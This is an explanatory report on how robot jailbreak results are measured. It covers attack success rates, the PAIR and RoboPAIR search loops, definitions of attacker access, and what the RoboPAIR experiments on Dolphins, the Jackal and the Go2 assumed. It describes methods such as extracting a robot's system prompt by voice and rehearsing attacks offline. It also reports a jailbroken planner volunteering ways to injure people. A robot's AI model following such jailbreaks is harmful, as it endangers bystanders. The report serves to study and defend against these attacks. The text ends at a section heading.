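# Attacker access and query budgets in robot jailbreak results

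## What a robot jailbreak is and what its success rate counts

A robot jailbreak is an input, usually a typed or spoken instruction, that gets a robot controlled by a language model to carry out an action the model would normally refuse. The term comes from chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Users found wordings that got round this training, and researchers then automated the search for them. Such attacks also worked when companies and laboratories used the same models to control robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked a self-driving model and two physical robots, and obtained plans or movements for tasks such as blocking an emergency exit and running into a person.

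Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful tasks that the attack got the robot or its model to carry out. The rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on what the attacker knew, what the attacker could access and how many tries the test allowed.

### From a spoken command to a moving robot

The Go2, a four-legged robot that Unitree Robotics put on sale in July 2023, has a voice mode in which a language model determines what the robot does. Suppose the owner tells it to turn right. Speech recognition transcribes the words, sometimes wrongly. The robot's software then sends the transcript to the language model along with the system prompt. The system prompt contains the manufacturer's hidden text instructions and comes before any user command. The language model is the planner, which turns the instruction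 into steps for the robot. Here it writes a short spoken reply and Python code that calls the robot's rotation function with an angle of 90 degrees. The software extracts and runs the code, and the robot turns.

Robey and colleagues extracted the Go2's system prompt, so the middle of this chain is unusually well documented. The prompt gives the planner the character of a playful family pet and includes a warning that transcripts may contain sound-alike words. It also contains instructions to put every action inside a code block and to give "absolute priority" to executing commands correctly. The 24 functions it lists are the robot's action interface, the fixed set of functions through which the planner can move the robot or use its sensors. They include walking, sitting, dancing, taking a picture, answering a question about what the camera sees, and switching obstacle avoidance on or off.

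The planner cannot make the robot do anything outside that list, but this restriction is not a strong safeguard. Robey and colleagues found that they could assemble all seven of their harmful tasks from the ordinary functions. The same code for walking forward one metre is harmless in an empty room but harmful if a person is standing in the way. A guardrail, meaning a separate component that checks or changes the planner's output before the robot acts, therefore needs information about the room as well as the code.

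*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a general layout with a planning module, a translation module that converts the plan into machine commands, an execution module (the motors and grippers), and a feedback loop that reports the outcome to the planner. On the Go2, the planner also does the translation, since it writes the function calls itself. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics that Robey's team also attacked, relies more on feedback. Its planner starts from a partial map, sends the robot somewhere, receives an update on what the robot found, and plans again, so one user instruction can set off several rounds of planning.

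A vision-language-action model replaces most of this chain. It maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motion, with no list of functions in between and no written plan that a person or program could inspect first. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that text jailbreaks developed for language models can reach the full action space of commonly used models of this kind (every movement the model can output), and that the effect often persists over long stretches of motion. The best-known robot attacks, including the one described below, work on planners that write plans or code, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to vision-language-action models without a new test.

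### What the rate counts

*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaks for AI agents, which act through tools as well as answering in text. An attack counts only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy and thereby induces prohibited output, reasoning, storage, tool use or execution. An input that merely diverts the system from one permitted job to another does not count. To jailbreak a robot, an attacker must get the planner both to agree to the task and to produce output the robot can run. Huang and colleagues note that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail the second requirement, because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist.

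In this report, a trial is one complete run of an attack on one task, and a target query is one input sent to the attacked system that returns one response. A trial may contain one target query or many. Even among the fixed, unautomated attacks that Robey and colleagues compare, one needs at least two target queries because it sends a second request after the robot refuses the first.

Robey and colleagues define the rate in the plainest possible way:

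$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of successful jailbreaks}}{\text{number of attempted jailbreaks}}$$

They ran five trials on each of seven tasks per system, so their figure is a share of 35 trials, which can differ a good deal from a share of tasks. An older chatbot attack called PAIR succeeded on the Go2 in 17 of 35 trials, or 49 percent. But it succeeded at least once on five of the seven tasks, so a tester who counted any success in five tries would have reported 71 percent from the same data. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object to the name "attack success rate" for this reason. They argue that researchers who use the name are computing the share of attack goals met, and that the rule for pooling several tries at one goal can raise this figure without any improvement in the attack.

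The success rate also counts tasks the model will do without a jailbreak. Dolphins, NVIDIA's self-driving language model, complied in all five trials when Robey's team simply asked it for a plan to drive through a stop sign. The automated attack's five successes on the same task count towards its total. Reports should therefore give the success rate for plain requests alongside the rate for the attack, as Robey and colleagues do. Plain requests worked in 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 1 of 35 on the Jackal and 3 of 35 on the Go2, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the successes.

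A more formal definition comes from Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, a benchmark for attacks on robot models. Slightly condensed, it reads:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal{D}, A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(\pi(x + \delta^{A}) \models g^{\mathrm{adv}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test cases, $x$ is an instruction with its camera image, $\delta^{A}$ is the change that attack $A$ makes to them, $\pi$ is the model, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the output achieves the harmful goal $g^{\mathrm{adv}}$. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts needed to find $\delta^{A}$, so the rate is the same whether the attacker found it on the first attempt or the five-hundredth.

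Studies also differ in what they count as success. Robey and colleagues accepted a written driving plan from Dolphins but required physical movement from the Go2. Yeke and colleagues had the model answer "okay" or "deny" and counted "okay" as a success, although no robot moved.

### How a program searches for a jailbreak

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is the starting point for the main robot attack. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it to replace the slow human work of rewording a request until a chatbot gives in. It uses one language model to attack another, and needs nothing from the attacked model except its answers. A round goes like this:

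1. The attacker model, which has instructions and a stated objective, writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target, the model under attack, receives the prompt and responds. It sees no earlier attempts, so every candidate meets a target with no memory of the previous ones.
3. A judge, usually a third model, reads the prompt and the response and scores whether the response amounts to a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the program adds the prompt, the response and the score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

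The loop ends when the judge reports a jailbreak or after $K$ rounds. The feedback in the last step distinguishes PAIR from blind repetition, because the attacker model writes each candidate with the full record of what failed. Chao and colleagues' standard setting ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, which caps the search at 90 target queries per task. Against GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, with an average of 23.7 queries per success. Searches that ran out of rounds aren't included in that average, so they don't raise it.

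The judge decides when the search stops, so its errors affect the result. If it wrongly reports a jailbreak, the search ends with a prompt that doesn't work, and if it misses a real one, the program keeps sending queries after it has succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88 percent of cases, but raised false alarms on 16 percent of the harmless ones. The team chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier with open weights, which had a false-alarm rate of 7 percent but missed 47 percent of real jailbreaks. This deliberately conservative choice probably made PAIR look somewhat weaker than it was.

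PAIR did badly on robots for another reason. Robey and colleagues observed that its prompts tended to draw out information, such as a tutorial or a story, when the attacker needed code that would run. When the prompts did produce code, it often called functions that didn't exist or ignored the robot's surroundings. PAIR succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal, which the team attributed to errors in using the action interface.

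Their own method, RoboPAIR, keeps PAIR's loop but adds robot-specific instructions and a syntax checker. The attacker model's instructions now contain the robot's action interface and examples of harmful actions, and the judge's instructions tell it to consider whether the response contains code. The syntax checker is another language model that scores each response from one to ten, where one means the robot could not execute the code and ten means every function in it exists in the action interface. The judge also scores from one to ten, whereas the original PAIR judge gave a yes or no.

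RoboPAIR stops early only when both scores reach their thresholds. Robey and colleagues set both thresholds to the maximum of ten and limited the search to $K = 10$ rounds. If no prompt met both thresholds within ten rounds, they used the one with the highest score. Two human experts also checked all the jailbreaks. A search can therefore run out of rounds and still count as a success if its highest-scoring prompt works.

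Each round makes four model calls, one each to the attacker, target, judge and syntax checker. A full trial therefore uses at most ten target queries and forty model calls. The limit had to be low because robots have limited computing power and, unlike a chatbot service, cannot answer dozens of queries in parallel. RoboPAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so a person can speak them to a robot that only takes voice commands. Some chatbot attacks produce strings of meaningless characters, which are much harder to read aloud.

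Even when each search is limited to ten rounds, the success rate doesn't show how many queries the attack used. In a test of seven tasks with five trials each, an attack that always succeeds uses 35 target queries if every search ends in its first round, and 350 if every search needs all ten. The success rate is 100 percent in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the testers also report how the rate varies with the number of queries allowed.

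RoboPAIR remains a standard attack. Yeke and colleagues ran it in 2026 against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots. With no defence in place, its success rate ranged from 17 percent on one set of test scenes to 81 percent on another. The attack and the model were the same throughout, so the success rate depends on the set of tasks as much as on the attack.

### Three identical numbers

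In the 2024 experiments, Robey and colleagues labelled Dolphins white-box, the Jackal gray-box and the Go2 black-box, meaning roughly that the attacker had full access, partial access, or access only through inputs and outputs. RoboPAIR succeeded in 35 of 35 trials on each system, so the reported success rate was 100 percent at all three levels of access.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite meaning only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which goals the attacker might pursue, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the information and resources available. Two rates can be compared if their underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability properly. As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a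 new drug with three-year survival under the old one. That comparison would be worthless even if both figures were accurate.

On this view, the three results of 100 percent estimate different probabilities that happen to be equal, since the attacker started with different access each time. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but it leaves open what people outside the laboratory can conclude from them. A manufacturer that keeps its system prompt secret will want to know whether the secrecy gave any protection, and a buyer will want to know whether a visitor who can only talk to the robot could repeat the attack. A regulator may have all three results to interpret.

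## Describing what the attacker knows and can reach

Security researchers usually label an attack white-box, gray-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows and can reach. They used these labels for attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors years before anyone jailbroke a robot, and some robot studies add a fourth, no-box. Each label covers several facts about the attacker, but studies differ in which facts they include, so two tests with the same label can involve quite different attackers.

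### Where the definitions conflict

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which has the nearest thing to official definitions of white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks. NIST (2025) defines them by how much the attacker knows. The attacker has full knowledge in a white-box attack, little or none in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive models, such as classifiers, and extends them to generative models in a short passage.

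The table compares NIST's wording with that of six other works. The RoboPAIR paper by Robey and colleagues and the survey by Huang and colleagues cover robot jailbreaks in general. The no-box label comes from *BADROBOT*, in which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) jailbroke robot arms by voice. Two other papers present guardrails. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, which writes safety rules for the robot's current surroundings and checks each plan against them. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a check on whether an authorised operator approved the action. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*.

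| Source | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box or no-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Full knowledge, including training data and architecture | Anything in between, such as the parameters without the training data | Minimal or no knowledge, possibly with query access |
| Robey and colleagues | Weights, action interface and system parameters | Limited access; the planner cannot control lower-level components | Queries to the language model only |
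| Huang and colleagues | Complete knowledge of model and robot | Knows, for example, which model the robot uses; no access to motor controllers or hardware safety filters | No internal knowledge, only ordinary text or voice input; "no-box" is a synonym |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not defined | Not defined | No-box: an ordinary voice user with no prior knowledge and no automated search |
| *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* | State of the guardrail and of the robot's map | Either the map or the guardrail's internal specifications | The guardrail's inputs and outputs |
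| Chepuri and Srivastava | Complete policy, order of checks and reasons for rejection, but no cryptographic keys | Mission format, available actions and type of defence | The generated plan and whether the robot executed or rejected it |
| Park and colleagues | Not defined | Token log-probabilities, without gradients | Not defined |

Robey and colleagues define gray-box partly by how the robot is built. Under their definition, the planner works through a high-level action interface and cannot control components such as motor controllers or output filters. Although the attacker had access to the Jackal's language model, system prompt and system architecture, they called the robot gray-box because its planner could not adjust the sensors or bypass the action interface. That restriction is the same however much the attacker knows, so it isn't a fact about the attacker. It would also make the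 Go2 gray-box, since its planner is restricted in the same way. Huang and colleagues' survey rewords the definition so that the attacker, not the planner, lacks access to the low-level systems. This is clearer, but someone who has read only the survey will probably think the Jackal's attacker knew less than Robey's team did.

Papers also disagree about which part of the system an attacker must know to count as white-box. RoboGuard's white-box attacker saw the state of the guardrail and of the robot's map, but the planner ran on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) also uses "white-box" for an attacker who sees a guardrail's rules and verdicts but no weights. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of attacks on machine learning in general, uses "gray-box" for nearly the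 reverse, an attacker who knows the model, its parameters and its training data but not the defence added to it. Mia and colleagues don't use "gray-box" and call an attacker white-box if they have either the model's internals or information about the defence.

A narrower disagreement is whether black-box access includes token log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. These scores can show an attacker that a prompt is weakening a refusal before the visible answer changes. Park and colleagues call an attack that reads them gray-box. Mia and colleagues exclude them from black-box access, as do Luo and Han (2026) in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a comparison of chatbot defences. NIST's glossary defines *query access* as any ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations, and the NIST taxonomy treats log-probabilities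 as a richer form of that access, so an attacker could know nothing about a model and still receive them.

The term "black-box" has no settled meaning. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker cannot observe the model's outputs. That definition would exclude PAIR and RoboPAIR, which both work by reading the target's answers. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "fully black-box" for an attacker who never queries the robot and only places signs or objects where its camera will see them.

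Confusing black-box with no-box matters most when counting queries. Zhang and colleagues' no-box attacker talks to the robot as any user might and attempts the jailbreak on the spot. They rule out gradient search because the attacker lacks the necessary knowledge, and search by repeated queries because of its cost. Huang and colleagues treat no-box as another name for black-box, but they describe black-box attacks as relying on extensive trial and error, which Zhang and colleagues exclude. A separate paper by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, adopts the no-box label from BadRobot for an attack called Blindfold. Unlike Zhang's attacker, who improvises as an ordinary user, Blindfold's attacker has a limited query budget, may study the robot's surroundings beforehand, and prepares the attack on an open model run locally.

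### The access profile

NIST's taxonomy lists what attackers can do separately from what they know, and this separation is a better starting point than the taxonomy's labels. Capabilities include sending queries, altering documents that the model will read, and changing the model's parameters. The separation helps describe the attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, who knows little more than the model's name but can rearrange the robot's surroundings.

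There is also an older precedent for itemising knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine-learning classifiers, writes the knowledge of a white-box attacker as

$$\theta_{PK} = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

where $PK$ stands for perfect knowledge, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ its parameters. Gray-box attackers lack some of these. An access profile does the same for a robot, with items suited to a system that has a prompt, a list of functions and a physical location.

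1. Weights and gradients. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. With them an attacker can compute gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would shift the answer, and can search for a jailbreak without contacting the robot. Reading the weights is different from changing the ones the robot runs, which would let an attacker train away the refusals.
2. Identity and version of the model. An attacker who knows the model can rehearse on it through its developer's service. Robey and colleagues could not be certain which GPT version the Go2 used, so they prepared prompts on two. PAIR's 17 successes on the robot came from prompts it had found on GPT-3.5, and those it found on GPT-4 succeeded in only 13 of 35 trials.
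3. System prompt. Park and colleagues kept their attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, to one that gave the chatbot a personality. One attack on a Llama 2 model went from 2 to 58 percent success, and another, on Llama 3.1, fell from 54 to 2 percent. Their targets were small open chatbots, but the result suggests that an attacker who rehearses with the wrong system prompt may misjudge an attack in either direction.
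4. Action interface. The names and limits of the robot's functions help an attacker obtain a plan that will run. In simulation, Huang, Yang and colleagues found that hand-written action sequences often got past the planner's refusals and then failed because they didn't fit the robot's constraints.
5. The robot's map of its surroundings. A harmful plan needs a real person, door or object in a known place. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker may know how the environment responds to the robot's actions and can use this to predict its behaviour. In a public place an attacker can learn part of the map by looking around.
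6. Guardrail rules. These include the order of the checks and any reasons the guardrail gives for a rejection. Chepuri and Srivastava reveal all of this to their white-box attacker, since they don't want the defence to depend on hiding how it works.
7. What the attacker sees back. This ranges from nothing at all to the robot's motion, its reply in text or speech, the written plan, or a numerical score. Searches such as PAIR depend on it. Chepuri and Srivastava's black-box attacker reads the generated plan, which a bystander watching a robot cross a room usually cannot do.
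8. Input channel. An attacker might type, speak, hold up a sign or plant a document. Spoken prompts have to survive transcription. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of attacks through images, the attacker controls only the picture and cannot touch the user's instruction.
9. Physical presence. The profile should state whether the attacker must be near the robot and whether they may move things. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* bars its attacker from changing the environment directly, while the attacker who places signs depends on doing so.
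10. Account or pairing. Some robots may obey anyone within earshot and others only a paired phone or a logged-in operator. Huang, Yang and colleagues assume a robot in a place such as a shopping mall, where anyone can give it commands. Under AuthGuard-R an authenticated operator can change the mission, while the same words from a bystander count only as an observation.
11. A private copy to rehearse on. This could be a second robot, a simulator or a similar model. It lets the attacker make mistakes unseen and keeps most of the attempts away from the target.

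Few studies have varied these items one at a time. The best evidence comes from RoboGuard, which was tested in simulation against several versions of the same attack, with 210 trials each. Prompts that RoboPAIR had prepared against the unguarded planner succeeded in 2.3 percent of trials. When the attacker instead ran the search against the guarded robot and saw only the guardrail's inputs and outputs, the success rate was 2.5 percent. It rose to 2.9 percent for an attacker who also saw the robot's map, 3.8 percent for one who saw the guardrail's specifications, and 5.2 percent for one who saw both. All four attacks on the guarded robot used 15 language-model queries, so extra queries can't explain the rise. But the rise is only from roughly five successes to eleven, which is too few to estimate the effect of any one item reliably.

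*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* found larger increases in attack success when the attacker had access to the guardrail's reasoning. Successes rose from 4 to 7 in 70 tasks against RoboGuard, and from 2 to 6 against another guardrail, SafePlan. No attacks succeeded against the study's own system, RuleGraph, in either condition. The better-informed attacker also ran its search directly against the guarded system, so the increases can't be attributed to the extra information alone.

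### What the attack used, and when the attacker got it

A profile needs to separate the access that was available from the access the attack used, because a paper's label may describe either one. Robey and colleagues labelled Dolphins white-box because its weights are public, even though RoboPAIR only sent it prompts and read the answers. All seven of Park and colleagues' target models were open, but they labelled PAIR black-box because it doesn't use a model's internals.

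If an attack succeeds without using the weights, an attacker who lacks them but matches the rest of the profile could do the same. An attack that fails without using the weights provides no evidence about attackers who would use them, so reporting the failure as robustness to white-box attack would overstate the defence. *Repeat-After-Me* carefully separates access from use, granting that many attackers might know the system prompt or the chat history but stating that its own attacks use neither.

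An attacker can have access that is of no practical use. One gray-box category in *Wild Patterns* includes attackers who know the learning algorithm but find it too complex to optimise against directly. They prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they train to stand in for the target. An entry such as "algorithm known, attack prepared on a surrogate" records both facts.

Access can also change during an attack. Robey and colleagues began with the access any Go2 owner has, which is to give the robot voice commands through a phone app. They extracted the system prompt and the name of the model from the robot. They then ran the search offline, on OpenAI's models with the extracted prompt, and read the resulting prompts aloud to the robot. It is fair to call their initial access black-box, but by the time they ran the search they knew the system prompt and, from it, the action interface.

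Security researchers have long recognised this kind of staged attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) observes that an attacker can gain white-box knowledge by first reverse-engineering the model, and NIST lists prompt extraction as a separate attack. A profile should therefore list initial and acquired access separately and explain how the attacker got from one to the other. For the Go2, the system prompt entry would read "not held at the start; extracted by voice; used in the offline search". This entry shows the manufacturer that an ordinary user of the robot could extract the prompt. The queries used for the extraction are also part of the attack, even though a success rate computed afterwards leaves them out.

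### Cases that strain the labels

Suppose a manufacturer trains an open model further for its robot and keeps the resulting weights, the system prompt and the guardrail private. The attacker doesn't have the weights that run on the robot, so the attack isn't white-box. Calling it black-box is also misleading, because the attacker can download the open model and compute gradients on it. NIST warns that the weaknesses of a base model can affect products built on it. Luo and Han count an attack as black-box if the target returns only text, even when the attacker developed the prompt with full access to a surrogate. That rule is consistent, but the label alone doesn't show how the attacker prepared. In the profile, the entry for weights would read "base model available, deployed version not", and the entry for a private copy would name the surrogate. If the manufacturer hasn't said which base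 model it used, the attacker has to find out, and the model's identity counts as acquired access. Only a test can show how well an attack carries over from the base model to the product.

A leaked system prompt gives later attackers a different starting point on the same robot. Robey and colleagues had to acquire the Go2's prompt, but they published a translation, so anyone who has attacked a Go2 since then could start with it. A profile therefore needs a date. It also needs the robot's software version, because an update can replace the prompt, and an attacker who rehearses with the old one may see success rates that are far too high or far too low. The entry could read "public since 2024, not confirmed for the current software". The action interface entry changes along with the prompt entry.

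An attacker who buys the same robot remains black-box under most of the definitions above, because the purchase doesn't reveal the planner's weights. But the buyer now has a private copy that moves, answers and refuses much as the target does. They can try hundreds of prompts at home, attempt to extract the system prompt, and approach the target only once something works. BadRobot's no-box attacker, by contrast, improvises in front of the robot. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* excludes the buyer by forbidding its attacker to rent, replicate or probe the device. That restriction is reasonable for testing what a passer-by could do, but less reasonable for a robot that anyone can order.

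An attacker who buys a copy of the target robot to rehearse on still lacks the target's map and its owner's account, and the copy may run different software. Pairing can matter more than rehearsal. If the target accepts commands only from its owner's phone, an attacker with a working prompt still has to get that phone or find another way in.

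## What three 100 percent results assumed

In October 2024, Robey and colleagues reported that RoboPAIR had jailbroken Dolphins, the Jackal and the Go2 in every trial. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those experiments, so the success rates are poor evidence about a robot on sale today. But other papers still cite the rates, and the original paper has enough detail to work out what the attacker knew and could access in each case.

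### The design and the totals

Each attack had 35 trials on each robot, five for each of seven harmful actions. The team compared the two automated searches, PAIR and RoboPAIR, with three ways of asking that need no search:

- A direct request states the harmful task openly.
- The in-context attack takes two messages. After the planner refuses the direct request, the attacker asks again with fewer details about the situation.
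- The template attack puts the direct request inside a fixed text that someone wrote by hand beforehand.

Both searches ran for up to ten rounds. If no prompt met the thresholds, the team used the one with the best score, so each search produced a prompt to test. The table gives successes out of 35.

| Robot | Direct request | In-context | Template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
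| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2, search run on GPT-3.5 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |
| Go2, search run on GPT-4 | – | – | – | 13 | 35 |

The last row has only two entries because the fixed attacks involve no search. Readers may come across either PAIR figure for the Go2. In a blog post about the project, *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, Robey gives only the 13 and doesn't mention that those prompts came from GPT-4.

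On the Jackal, the in-context and template attacks failed only on the covert surveillance task. PAIR's five successes all came from that task, and it failed on the other six. The surveillance task ends in a description of a person, and PAIR's prompts tended to draw out information instead of movement, which probably explains the difference. A tester who tried the template first and PAIR second would have succeeded on all seven tasks without RoboPAIR. On the Go2, PAIR's total fell only from 17 to 13 between the two GPT models, but its successes at entering a keep-out zone fell from five to none.

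What the five trials on a task measure depends on the attack. A fixed attack repeats the same words, so its trials measure how much the planner's response varies. With RoboPAIR, a trial could be a fresh search or another attempt with a prompt the search had already found, and the paper doesn't specify which the team used on the Go2. The 35 successes there could represent 35 different prompts or as few as seven. The results tables also omit the round in which each search stopped. The paper's one clue is that RoboPAIR's first prompt usually worked on Dolphins.

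### Three tests of success

Robey and colleagues judged Dolphins only on the text it wrote, with no vehicle involved. They gave the model short clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving video, and counted a trial as successful if the model's plan would have led to a dangerous action in that scene. One successful answer has three short steps for driving into a construction zone and staying there.

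On the Jackal, the robot had to execute actions that brought about the harmful behaviour. The planner's available actions included giving a written answer as well as moving the robot, and some of the published successes end with a written answer. In the bomb task, the planner named a spot near a person. In the warehouse task, where the goal was to knock a shelf onto someone, it sent the robot to inspect the shelf and then wrote that it would knock the shelf over.

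The Go2 faced the strictest test, since it had to physically perform the requested action, but the actions were simple. Its version of the bomb task was to walk forward one metre and sit down, while the Jackal had to choose a place where a bomb would do harm. The two robots share seven task names, but the instructions differ. One of the paper's Go2 examples calls a walking function by a name that isn't in the robot's action interface. The example may come from the offline search rather than a trial on the robot, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

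Two human experts checked the jailbreaks, which makes each count more trustworthy, but the counts still aren't comparable because the experts assessed a written plan in one case and a walking robot in another.

### The attacker's access on each robot

The table gives an access profile for each robot, reconstructed from the paper and Robey's blog post.

| Item | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
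| Label in the paper | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
| Weights and gradients | Public; the attack made no use of them | Private | Private |
| Identity of the model | Known | Known (GPT-4o) | Acquired through the product; probably GPT-3.5 |
| System prompt | None reported | Known | Not held at the start; acquired through the product; used in the offline search |
| Action interface | Known; five driving commands | Known | Acquired with the system prompt |
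| Surroundings | Seven video clips | Some locations given in the task wording; partial map held by the planner | Door, shelf or person one metre ahead, according to the task wording |
| Guardrail | None reported | None reported | None reported; the planner could switch off obstacle avoidance |
| What the attacker saw back | Written plan | Written reasoning and plan; motion | Offline, text and code; on the robot, reply and motion |
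| Input channel | Typed text with video | Typed text | Speech through the phone app |
| Physical presence | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Account or pairing | None | Operator's chat window | Unitree's phone app |
| Private copy | Anyone can download the target | The planner was the team's own | OpenAI's models with the robot's system prompt |

Although Dolphins was white-box, RoboPAIR did not use its weights. Robey explains that the team focused on black-box attacks because these also work when the attacker has more access. This is a sensible way to cover many robots with one method, but it left untested how much the weights would help an attacker. The paper's discussion mentions manipulating a planner's weights as a possible future attack.

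The Jackal's attackers knew more about it than the gray-box label suggests. Ravichandran, Pappas and Kumar, three of the five people behind RoboPAIR, had built the robot's planner, *SPINE* (2024), with two other colleagues. Few outside attackers would understand the planner as well as they did.

SPINE's design may also have helped the attack. It was built for missions with incomplete instructions, so the language model works out which subtasks a request implies and has the robot explore where the map has gaps. An attacker can leave out details and rely on the planner to supply them. Robey and colleagues found that the jailbroken planner often added suggestions. When they asked it to find weapons, it described how someone could use desks and chairs to injure people.

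The black-box label fits the Go2 attacker only at the start. According to Robey, RoboPAIR works best with the robot's action interface and, if possible, its system prompt, and neither was public. The team obtained both through the product, then ran the search offline and read the resulting prompts aloud to the robot. They had borrowed the robot from another laboratory, so they had the access of an owner with a phone rather than a passer-by.

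Summaries of the experiments have mostly kept the labels but left out these conditions. The university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), gave a single 100 percent rate for all three systems. Choi's IEEE Spectrum article, *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, mentioned that RoboPAIR had the robot's action interface, but it presented the three labels as levels of difficulty and said the Go2's attackers could only send prompts and receive responses.

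Research papers have done much the same. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* gives the three labels, the robots and the 100 percent rates, while Chepuri and Srivastava mention only the labels. A reader of the survey could reasonably conclude that someone with no inside knowledge had run RoboPAIR on a Go2 and succeeded every time.

### Why the three rates don't measure the effect of access

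To measure the effect of access, a tester would change only the access and keep the robot, the model, the tasks and the success test fixed. Between Dolphins and the Jackal, all of these changed at once. The Jackal and the Go2 had tasks with the same names, but different planners, instructions and success tests. The equal results could mean that access made no difference, or that a weaker planner made up for poorer access.

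Even a matched comparison could not show that more access raises the success rate if the attacker with the least access succeeds in every trial. More access could still reduce the number of rounds or the hours of work, but the published tables contain neither. Wojcik and Choi both report that RoboPAIR needed "just days" to reach 100 percent on the three systems, but neither breaks that time down by robot or separates preparing the attack from running it.

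Comparing PAIR with RoboPAIR is more informative, because the robot, the tasks and the limit of ten rounds stay the same. Across the three robots, using the GPT-3.5 figure for the Go2, PAIR succeeded in 31 of 105 trials and RoboPAIR in all 105. The number of rounds therefore can't explain the improvement. Knowledge of the robot's functions can't be credited with all of it either, because RoboPAIR adds a syntax checker and other changes as well as the list of functions.

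A later experiment helps show how reliable the Jackal's 35 out of 35 was. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the same five researchers ran RoboPAIR against SPINE and GPT-4o again, at first without the new guardrail. They used ten wordings of each of the seven tasks in three simulated environments with randomly varied contents. RoboPAIR succeeded in 92.3 percent of the 210 trials, compared with 82.3 percent for a template and 1.3 percent for direct requests. On a real Jackal, it again succeeded in all 35 trials. If the true rate were 92.3 percent, 35 independent trials would all succeed about one time in sixteen. The gap between simulation and robot could therefore be due to chance or to the simulated scenes, which the researchers were able to make harder.

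### A rehearsal on nearly the same planner

The Go2 result measures transfer, which means using an attack found on one system against another. The team's surrogate, the model on which it found the attacks, was unusually good because it came from the same company as the robot's planner, was possibly the same model, and had the robot's own system prompt. It lacked the speech recognition, the rest of Unitree's software and the robot's body.

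RoboPAIR's prompts from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked despite these differences. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attack is strong whichever GPT version the robot used, and the figures support that conclusion. But they don't report a search without the robot's system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success depended on access to it. An attacker who could only talk to the robot and guess at its functions might have done nearly as well with RoboPAIR, or much worse.

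PAIR's results on the Go2 are harder to interpret because a trial could fail either during the offline search or when a prompt that had worked offline was tried on the robot. Separating the two requires the offline success rate, but the paper reports only the rate on the robot. RoboPAIR doesn't have this problem, since all of its prompts worked on the robot.

The team ran the search offline, sending up to ten queries per trial to OpenAI's models. The robot needed to receive only the finished prompt, apart from the earlier questions the team had used to obtain its system prompt and the name of its model. Huang and colleagues describe such searches as slow and costly on a commercial robot that takes only voice commands. The team avoided most of that time and expense by searching on another system, and having the system prompt made that system a realistic substitute.

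### Attacks of one or two messages

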